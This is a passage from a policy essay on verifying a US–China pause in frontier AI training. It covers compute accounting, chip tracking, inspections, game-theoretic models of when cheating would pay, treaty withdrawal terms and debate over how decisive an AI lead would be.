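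One proposed solution is *compute accounting*. The operator keeps a register of every job its chips run, and the verifier confirms enough of it to show that the unexplained remainder is too small for a forbidden run. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, even an unexplained 3% is the work of 3,000 chips, which in six months could train a model about as large as any that a Chinese company has released.

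The verifier could check a declared job by repeating a few randomly chosen pieces on separate chips and comparing the results. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole job, but researchers still need better tests for fabricated records. Power meters would provide a separate check, because chips secretly doing extra work use more electricity than the declared jobs require, though Baker and colleagues expect the meters to leave fairly wide margins of error. Devices that sample the data passing between chips could be more precise, but the best versions would require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware around the chips.

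A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. In a large training run, the chips constantly send one another huge amounts of data to correct the model's parameters, while chips that answer questions need to exchange only short pieces of text with the outside world. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still serve users but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

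Scher and Thiergart think limiting communication bandwidth may be one of the most effective methods if governments need one soon. It would work with slightly modified existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But it would inconvenience honest users, because images and video need more bandwidth than text, and it might stop working if developers found ways to train with less communication. It also does little about *post-training*, the later and often smaller runs that improve a finished model, which Scher and Thiergart expect to become a substantial source of danger.

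The most precise information would come from the chips themselves. A chip could sign a tamper-proof record of its jobs, or prove roughly where it is by how fast it responds to signals from several known places. It could also stop working when its licence expired. Some of this technology already exists. Recent Nvidia chips offer *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing the other's. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this type of technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

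But these features were designed to keep out ordinary criminals, and a verifier would be relying on chips held by a government with years to attack them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component from Intel. If existing chips turned out to be too weak, replacing them would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million new H100s would cost $120 billion. It might be quicker to enclose existing chips in tamper-proof boxes, each with a small, simple processor that both governments had examined. That processor would do the monitoring, so nobody would have to trust the AI chip.

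### Finding undeclared sites

A careful cheater will choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose that inspectors would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% of those in hidden ones. If China cheated, it would use a hidden data centre and have a 30% chance of being caught. Better meters in the declared data centres would not raise that chance.

Satellites can pick out large construction sites and power lines, and infrared cameras can detect waste heat. A big project takes months to build, which allows time to spot it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures, which show that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build and the fastest planned gigawatt one would take 12. Satellite photographs are much less useful for identifying a building's purpose. Scher and Thiergart doubt that analysts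 could tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and analysts might mistake either for another industrial building, although the cooling equipment can reveal that it is a data centre. Scher and Thiergart think a search for buildings could succeed if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. The 16,000-chip cluster might well escape such a search, and they would rather rely on tracking chips.

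Intelligence agencies can combine photographs with intercepted messages, financial records, evidence from the chip trade and human sources, all without the other side's permission. Arms control offers good precedent for relying on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies, and American-Soviet arms treaties forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites. In a 2026 report on AI that automates AI research, IFP, the think tank that estimated the two countries' compute, urged American agencies to find out where foreign rivals keep large amounts of it. That advice makes sense even without a pause, and during one, an agency could hardly certify that China had stopped if it had never known what China was running.

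Whistleblowers and interviews are the cheapest methods and could begin almost at once. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees should be able to see part of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise a false statement. They also suggest that employees regularly meet inspectors in person, so that their government can't easily cut off contact. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for an informant's family, which would matter more than money to someone reporting on a secret project of the Chinese state.

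It is hard to say how well this would work in China, and the Soviet germ weapons programme is a discouraging precedent. A violator could also restrict the work to a small, closely watched group. That group could shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering, though people would still have to build and maintain the data centre. Interviewers also can't reliably tell when someone is lying. American intelligence agencies make their staff take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening.

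Several weak methods can add up to a strong one if they fail independently:

chance that at least one method works = 1 − (chance that method 1 fails × chance that method 2 fails × …)

If chip tracking, intelligence and whistleblowers each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a hidden cluster, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78%. It would be lower in practice, because the counterintelligence service that catches foreign spies also deters potential whistleblowers, so those two methods would tend to fail together. Chip tracking is valuable partly because it doesn't require anyone to take a personal risk.

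The agreement would also need a way to investigate suspected violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the host can't refuse. No country has ever used this right. The right may have deterred some cheating, but nobody knows how it would work against a great power.

### How much of this exists today

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 how long the main methods would take to prepare, given strong political support:

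| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count and identify chips | Under 1 year |
| Satellite searches | Under 1 year |
| Tracking of the relevant experts | Under 1 year |
| Joint control of what enters and leaves data centres | Under 2 years |
| Secure processors and boxes for existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, then about 1 to produce and fit |
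| Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years |

The estimates for the technical methods are of the time needed once serious work begins, and two years after they were made, hardly anyone had begun. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a newsletter post in favour of such research, traces the field to a 2020 paper and says that it is now producing pilot systems. In 2026 IFP was less positive, finding that none of the main technologies was mature and that most of the promising ones had not become working prototypes. It reported that, by "some optimistic measures", barely 50 people in the world were working on technical verification.

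Funding has also been short. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for work on secure processors of this type, with $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware methods more generally. A single rack of advanced AI servers can cost over $3 million. IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to provide test hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre. It also suggests a competition in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected, or for proving that another team broke theirs. This would be a good use of money, because nobody can judge a verification system from its designers' description alone.

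The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that confidential computing can already check low-sensitivity computations on a limited scale, but that a system fit for large-scale use may take a few years of intense effort. Those years would start when governments decide to pay for it.

Until then, inspectors would have to make up for the missing technology by counting chips in person, installing cameras, limiting the connections between groups of chips and staying on site. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements this way, even if they needed the agreements very soon. If they are right, Matheny was too pessimistic about what engineers and inspectors can do. But he spoke of *brokering* a verifiable pause, which would require governments to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres. The technical papers assume governments are willing to do this,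 and Matheny may have been right to doubt it.

### Smaller clusters and quieter research

Verification would get harder every year. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed to a third each year, the hidden cluster will shrink at the same rate:

chips needed after t years = chips needed today ÷ 3^t

A model that takes 16,000 chips to train today would take about 1,800 after two years, 590 after three and 65 after five. During a pause, that model might still be as good as any in use. Faster chips would reduce the numbers further. A verification system that would almost certainly detect a secret run to train that model in the first year could therefore be nearly useless by the fifth.

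Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't hold back a particular level of capability indefinitely. They see it as a way to gain time for people to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before everyone has them. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last much longer, so they would restrict research on algorithms. If the restrictions slowed progress to a tenth of its pace, matching the 16,000-chip cluster would still take about 9,200 chips after five years. Their plan depends on whether anyone can enforce such restrictions.

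In his 2026 paper on this question, Scher examines 28 possible measures. Some of his evidence is discouraging. He cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that developers had worked out about half of the new algorithms used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, with fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

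Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need a lot of compute to find out which ones work at scale. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors, or AI systems working for them, review the code of training runs on declared clusters and look for methods that nobody had published before the pause. A team could still develop such a method on a few hidden chips, but it would risk discovery by using it on a declared cluster. The review would not catch a project that did both its research and its training at a hidden site.

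For companies known to have the necessary skills, Scher suggests registering research plans in advance and stationing auditors on site, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He thinks that making the research illegal would by itself stop much of it, and guesses that worldwide effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems plausible for companies and universities, which mostly obey the law, but it is of little use for judging a secret project ordered by a government, since the scientists there would be obeying their superiors.

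AI systems that can do research by themselves would make a secret training run harder to detect. They would replace people who might reveal the project or make a mistake, and they could work on relatively few chips. A government would then need only hidden chips and a copy of a capable model. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. He would like an agreement to come into force before such systems exist, or at least to stop them from spreading. It may be too late for that, because AI companies are already automating parts of their research.

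Spreading a training run over many sites is a less fundamental problem. Several data centres with 5,000 chips each may be able to train one model together. Inspectors would therefore have to check sites of that size, which satellite searches for a few giant buildings would miss. But the project would still need the same total number of chips, and more people would have to know about its sites, so chip tracking and whistleblowers would still have a reasonable chance of exposing it. That chance would be much smaller if developers learned to train frontier models on large numbers of ordinary consumer computers, which nobody proposes to track.

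Premise 2 is therefore weakest for a frontier-size training run at the start of a pause, when governments know where most of the chips are. If a pause lasted many years while algorithms kept improving, the premise would probably become true.

### What inspectors could learn

Inspection also has a cost for honest governments. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2019 that this is a main reason why arms control is so rare. A government won't disarm unless it can see what its rival is doing, but whatever lets it see may also help it to attack or copy the rival. Roughly, an agreement is possible only if:

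access needed to reassure the verifier < access that would endanger the country inspected

When no level of access meets this condition, the two countries go on arming, even if both would prefer to stop.

AI looks hard to inspect safely, because an inspector who can read a model's code and parameters well enough to confirm how a company trained it could also steal it. The parameters fit on a few storage devices, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. If Chinese inspectors took the best American model home, the United States would immediately lose its lead. American inspectors might learn less about algorithms in China, but they could find out how many chips China has, where they came from and which military projects use them.

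The location of data centres is probably the easiest secret to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, although each could have used the information to choose targets. Models and code need more protection, and most of the technical proposals try to limit what the inspector sees. An inspector could check limits on the connections between chips without seeing the code. A chip that proves its location only has to reveal the general area. IFP describes an AI inspector that would examine a company's systems, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

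Baker and colleagues also describe a building, trusted by both governments, where parts of declared jobs could be rerun. The inspecting country would supply and guard the chips so that it could trust the results. The inspected country would control everything around the chips, block radio signals and search people as they left, so that only a very small, agreed amount of information could get out. In principle, the inspecting country could confirm a declaration without learning anything else. For the most sensitive models, though, this would need far better security than data centres have now.

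*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that near-term research and policy can make agreements more likely by reducing these security concerns. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this work would reduce the access needed to reassure the verifier. It wouldn't help much with suspected secret sites, because an inspector who wants to know whether a guarded building contains 16,000 undeclared chips has to go inside, and the building may belong to an army or intelligence service that has other things to hide. Both governments have such buildings, so they would have to accept some intrusion there or some risk that the other was cheating.

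A full halt would be easier to inspect than Amodei's slower pace. Inspectors would need to know only that nobody is doing large training runs, which they can judge to a fair extent from the number of chips and how they are connected. Verifying a slower pace would require them to look at what companies are training and how much better it is, which are the secrets companies guard most closely. IFP similarly warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

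Before anyone stops training, governments could find out whether inspection is acceptable. The United States could propose that both countries count their chips and allow a few trial inspections, and make its own pause depend on the results. If China refused, American companies would not have given up any of their lead.

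## How long a pause could last before cheating paid

Inspectors can't be certain of catching a secret training run, but they only have to make cheating not worth the risk. Whether it is worth the risk depends on the chance of detection, how much a government expects to gain from leading, and how much it fears losing control of AI. Premise 4, which compares a Chinese lead with the danger from AI, therefore affects both whether a pause would hold and whether it is worth having. Whether cheating is worth the risk can also change during the pause.

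### A two-country example

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that the United States and China can each pause or race. Leading in AI is worth 1 to a country, parity 0.5 and trailing 0. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. Its probability is 40% if both race, 30% if only one does and 10% if both pause. Multiplying the value of a country's position by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe gives its payoff:

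| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 0.45 each | US 0, China 0.70 |
| US races | US 0.70, China 0 | 0.30 each |

Both countries would rather pause together than race together. But the United States gets more by racing whether China pauses (0.70 against 0.45) or races (0.30 against 0). The same is true for China, so without inspections both will race, even if neither government is reckless or malicious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

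Now suppose that when one country catches the other cheating, it resumes training and both are back in the race. A cheat then gets 0.30 if caught and 0.70 if not. Cheating stops paying once the chance of detection is high enough:

detection needed = (cheating − pausing) ÷ (cheating − racing) = (0.70 − 0.45) ÷ (0.70 − 0.30) = 62.5%

Two independent methods that each had a 40% chance of exposing the cheating would just reach this level, since at least one would succeed 64% of the time.

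A secret project might also be more dangerous than an open one, because nobody outside could criticise its safety tests. If racing alone carried a 60% risk of catastrophe, cheating would be worth only 0.40, and neither country would gain by it even if nobody was watching. But a country that paused while the other raced would still get nothing, so each would want good evidence that the other had stopped.

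A unilateral pause does badly in this example. It beats racing only if trailing is worth more than 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Parity is worth 0.5, so Washington would have to consider trailing China hardly worse than being level with it.

The calculations so far assume that a catastrophe is no worse than trailing, which favours the objectors. If a catastrophe is instead worth −1, as bad as leading is good, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If it is more than 1.25 times as bad as leading is good, honouring the pause is better than cheating even when cheating would go undetected, and if it is more than three times as bad, pausing alone is better than racing. Whether China would cheat, though, depends on how much Beijing fears a catastrophe, and Americans can't raise that fear just by being more worried themselves.

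The example also assumes that a country that cheats either is never caught or gains nothing. In a similar game, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses the chance that the first country to defect wins the race that follows. Quick detection might keep this chance close to 50%, while a long head start could make it much higher. Suppose that winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, that losing is worth nothing, and that a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. With a 50% chance of winning, defecting is worth 0.8 times as much as keeping the agreement. With an 80% chance, it is worth 1.28 times as much. Inspections that always catch cheating may therefore fail to deter it if they catch it late.

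### Four ways the race can go

The policy analyst Aditya Sinha based his criticism of Amodei's plan on a more general version of this game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries competing to build superintelligence, with one ahead. The preprint, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, has not been peer reviewed.

Racing makes a country faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk that it loses control. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary a great deal. Pausing carries no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). Losing control harms both countries, and the harm can be larger than the benefit of winning. Four outcomes are possible:

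| Name in the preprint | What the countries do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both think losing control far worse than losing the race |
| Preemption | Both race | Both fear the other's lead more, especially when they are nearly level |
| Trust | Both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to | The fear of losing control is strong, but not overwhelming |
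| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader is well ahead, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |

The formulas in the appendix give the point at which a country that expects its rival to pause will pause too:

harm of losing control ≥ (winner's advantage ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 ÷ uncertainty)) × rival's chance of winning − 1

The harm is a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. The uncertainty is about whether anybody can build superintelligence at all. The rival's chance of winning assumes that both countries do the same thing.

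Roussel and colleagues plot two values for uncertainty. At the lower value, 0.1, the formula predicts that two equal countries that believe the winner takes all will race unless losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust outcome, where they pause only if they trust each other. From 8.9 upward they pause even without trust. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because neither country can count on a sprint succeeding. Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

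Winner-takes-all talk makes agreement harder because it makes the winner's advantage seem larger. Sinha points out in The New Indian Express that Trump and Bessent treated that advantage as being as large as it could be when they said that whoever wins AI wins and that "nothing else would matter".

If the gap between the countries is wider, so that the leader would win 88% of the time when both do the same, the leader pauses once the harm exceeds about 1.4, whatever the follower does. The follower keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6, because it would probably lose a fair contest and has more to gain from a sprint. Sinha argued that cutting China's chip supply would not persuade it to stop sprinting. Roussel and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but their formula supports it, since widening the gap raises the follower's threshold. Amodei could answer that he wants the sprint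 to fail, and a wider gap does make it less likely to succeed.

Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which would move countries towards a pause. They cite the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries that year, and new government safety institutes. China signed the declaration, but most of the other evidence is Western, and Trump has since said that the feared disasters won't happen. They acknowledge that competition still dominates. In their model, countries choose only once, and nobody checks whether a rival has kept its promise.

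### How long a follower needs to catch up

Inspectors and the passage of time both matter in a later model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan asks how long each country would have to respond to a breakout, in which the other secretly resumes training.

The model's results depend on a scenario whose inputs, Gan says, are not estimates. In the scenario, a follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Gan took these figures, which are judgements, from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026).

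The follower advances in two ways:

follower's progress each month = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

The second part is diffusion, which slows as the follower catches up because there is less left to learn from the leader. Suppose a follower is six units behind and advances one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower advances one unit a month at first, but only 0.6 when it is three units behind and little more than 0.2 just before it catches up. Catching up takes about 12 months. If all its progress came from its own research, it would keep advancing one unit a month and catch up in six.

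In the full model, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start. That figure follows from the assumed lag and catch-up time, not from measurement. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a simpler version of the model gives a share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

If the scenario is right, the leader could stop alone for almost a year before the follower overtook it. Scher and colleagues guessed that a Chinese company might need only about six months. A leader that only slowed down would stay ahead as long as it moved at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. But at that pace its lead would shrink almost to nothing, and it would have no time to react if the follower sped up.

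Gan also estimates the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world. In the scenario, it is 80% if both countries race at full speed and 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months, does safety research, and then resumes. It is 27% if both pause for 12 months and 7% if both pause for 24. These figures apply if the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the finish, perhaps because it can then stop the other's project. If the follower carries on after the leader finishes, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, and a 24-month mutual pause lowers it only to 79%.

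Some rules that slow only the leader make things worse. In Gan's simulation, requiring developers to do their research with an older model lowers the risk from the leader's own AI when the follower is ignored, but raises the global risk from 80% to 87% when the follower races. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a less careful rival catch up. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one would work in a similar way, though Gan did not test that proposal. Spreading the delay more evenly does much better. If the leader puts 5% of its compute into making AI more capable and 25% into safety throughout, the global risk is 41%.

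### The shrinking response window

In a mutual pause, Gan's two countries stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research and keep acquiring chips. Their compute doubles every six months, but their potential research speed doubles only once a year because of diminishing returns. A government that cheats later in the pause therefore starts with more compute and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

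Gan calls the time available to find a breakout and respond to it the *response window*. For a breakout by the follower, this is its catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart training. With an instant restart, the figures are:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Detection rate needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% |
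| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% |

The detection rates come from a game much like the two-country example. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks the pause undetected, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Gan calculates these payoffs by valuing survival at 1 and strategic control of AI at 4, dividing control equally unless one country pulls ahead, and subtracting the costs of development and delay. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

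The formula used above gives the detection needed:

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

This is about half the 62.5% in the earlier example, mainly because a cheat who is caught loses much more by falling back into a race. Inspectors have to reach 32% before the follower catches up, and the chance that they find a breakout within the window is:

1 − e^(−detection rate × window in months)

When the window shrinks by half, the detection rate has to double.

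Both countries have to agree to pay for better detection. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each than racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys a detection rate of about 5.6% a month, which deters cheating only if the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. Its catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9. More monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost each country more than 1.5, so both would rather race.

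If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and the agreement would hold through month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause. Gan's game no longer applies after that, because the scheduled restart would come before a cheating country could catch up, so cooperation doesn't break down at that point. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never start the pause.

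A 32% chance of detection also means that 68% of breakouts would succeed. If both governments weigh their chances as the model assumes, this is not a problem because neither will try. But that would do little to reassure an official who thinks the other side is reckless. Cutting the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would require a detection rate of about 19% a month, which would cost more than three times what either country would pay.

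### What changes the date

Small changes to the scenario can move month 18.9 a long way:

| Change to the scenario | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (limit of the example) |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would control 55% after a contested race | 10.8 |
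| Diffusion provides 61% of the follower's early progress | 8.0 |
| Diffusion provides 41% | 2.5 |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never starts |

The diffusion rows deserve the most attention because some outside evidence bears on them. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without what they learn from American ones. That suggests a share nearer to a half than to 81%, although the estimate doesn't measure quite the same thing as Gan's. If the share is nearer to a half, and nothing else in the scenario changed, the agreement would stop holding between month 2.5 and month 8.

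The rows for equal countries matter because Gan assumes that the capability gap stays fixed, whereas under a cap on training the follower could legally catch up. Once both countries reach the cap, any secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead, and whether cheating pays then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. The rival's compute also matters, because a follower six months behind but with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

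Other assumptions make the window look too short. Gan assumes the cheating country runs its whole national program in secret, with all the compute it would otherwise have used. If inspectors were watching its declared data centres, it would have to rely on hidden chips. With a quarter of the compute, its own research would go at half speed. An agreement could also restrict purchases of new chips, which would slow the growth in compute that eventually makes cheating worthwhile.

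The date also depends on the assumption that a breakout is decisive once the cheat passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader during the pause but still lose the race. Even if the leader waited the full 36 months before restarting, it would finish first, in month 39.6. The date therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because the cheat could use it to attack.

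The United States, as the leader, can cheat too, and Beijing would want to know how much warning it would get. The main example assumes that China has a fixed 12 months to respond to an American breakout. If that window also shrank as American compute grew, the agreement could stop holding in month 12.4.

Deterrence also requires a credible threat to start racing again. The threat is credible under Gan's payoffs because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But the risks in the game are much lower than in the wider scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather stay behind than race, and the follower would know it, so no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous and the threat more credible. In this higher-risk version, the agreement can hold only from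 month 6.1 to month 10.4. An American government that took the danger of AI very seriously could therefore find it harder to deter cheating, unless Beijing feared the danger just as much.

Using any of these dates to plan a treaty would be a mistake. The scenario is more useful for showing that a constant lead gives less protection as compute grows, so monitoring has to improve during a pause even if nothing seems to have changed. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, with its five-year pause, would have to keep passing this test far past month 18.9. Reducing diffusion would help by lengthening the follower's catch-up time. In the scenario, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to that time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3.

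### Leaving an agreement

A country that wants to end a pause doesn't have to cheat if it can leave legally. In a July 2026 paper, Finke examined how eight arms-control and environmental agreements handle withdrawal. They mostly cover what happens when one member wants to leave, and none lists conditions under which the agreement has achieved its purpose and ends.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, let any member leave after about 14 years with two years' notice and no explanation. Japan gave notice, and the treaty ended for everyone. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union ran for 15 years and allowed earlier withdrawal, with six months' notice, if "extraordinary events" threatened a country's supreme interests. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't accept its withdrawal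 as valid. New START, which later replaced START, was renewed only days before it was due to expire. Russia then announced it was suspending its participation, and the treaty has now lapsed.

For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that caps training compute and sets up a body to propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members had not agreed on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. Any member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The case Finke has in mind is an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up, and he chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long.

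Good conditions for ending a pause are hard to write. A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may not be safe by then, and developers would spend the last months preparing to resume training at full speed. Requiring approval from a council of experts would tie the decision more closely to the danger, but governments might disagree with the experts about which dangers count. Members could wait for a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident on purpose.

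The four months' notice looks adequate for most of Gan's scenario, since a follower that left openly at month 24 would still need 5.7 months to catch up. It might not be adequate later, because a follower could give notice, prepare its data centres legally during the four months, and begin training with more compute than it had when the pause began. Open withdrawal is still less dangerous than a breakout, because the other members would know it was coming.

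Finke's five years are much harder to reconcile with Gan's timeline. The two papers make different assumptions, and Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for complying. But if compute grew as fast as Gan assumes, a five-year treaty would need either a detection standard that tightened every year or a limit on new chips. It might be easier to agree on a shorter first term and renew it only if inspections were working. The risk is that a government that had caught up could easily leave at the renewal date.

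### How bad a Chinese lead would be

All these calculations depend on what each country thinks it would lose by trailing. On 8 September 2026, Bessent said at a Breitbart News event in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." According to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he suggested that America's large defence budget would not protect it. His remarks seem aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as adding, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

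In the two-country example, Bessent puts the value of trailing at 0 or lower. He doesn't explain in these remarks how an AI lead would make the American armed forces useless. Two months later, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" and described a dialogue meant to prevent misunderstandings. He evidently thinks the contest leaves some room for cooperation.

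Amodei shares Bessent's fear, partly because he thinks Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, which would harm China as much as anyone. That risk is a reason to slow China down or include it in a pause, but it is a reason for Americans to race only if they would be much more careful than the Chinese. Amodei's other reason, that a China in control of its AI could dominate democracies militarily, does support premise 4. His company, Anthropic, has also given the milder reason that leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI.

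Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, thinks Amodei asserts the military danger without demonstrating it. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that it needs weapons and defences to match China's. But he asks what China would lead in, by how much, and for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other used AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and a small advantage might disappear within a month.

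Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one country can do to the other, as it would if a Chinese system could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor counter. Ranking higher on a leaderboard is not evidence that a country has such a system. Military drones also need minerals, factories, engineers, and armed forces that know how to use them. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China.

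He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but treats China's AI as an obedient weapon of the state. This criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei discusses the alignment risks first and considers obedient AI as the case in which China avoids them. But it does expose a problem for anyone who thinks a lead would be permanent. The usual argument for permanence is that the leader's AI will improve itself too quickly for anyone else to catch up. In that case the leader would also have the least time to make its systems safe, and an American lead might not remain under American control. If AI improves more slowly, it is easier to control, but a Chinese lead is also easier to overcome.

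Premise 4 is therefore most plausible to someone who expects progress to be fast enough to make a lead decisive and expects the leader to keep control. Bessent assumes both in his remarks without arguing for either. Bauschard shows that the military case is incomplete, but not that a Chinese lead would be harmless. The cyberattack he gives as an example would be serious.

If both governments took a view closer to Bauschard's, cheating would be less attractive. Suppose that in the two-country example, leading is worth only 0.6 and trailing 0.4. Cheating alone would then be worth 0.42, less than the 0.45 from a mutual pause, so neither country would gain by breaking the agreement even if nobody could detect the cheating. A unilateral pause would still be worth slightly less than racing, 0.28 compared with 0.30.

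There is little evidence about which view Beijing takes. NDTV Profit reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of the Chinese think tank Centre for China and Globalisation, said in a speech that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". That sounds closer to Bessent's view than to Bauschard's, though Gao doesn't speak for the government. If Scott Alexander is right that most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, they would see less to gain by cheating on a pause.
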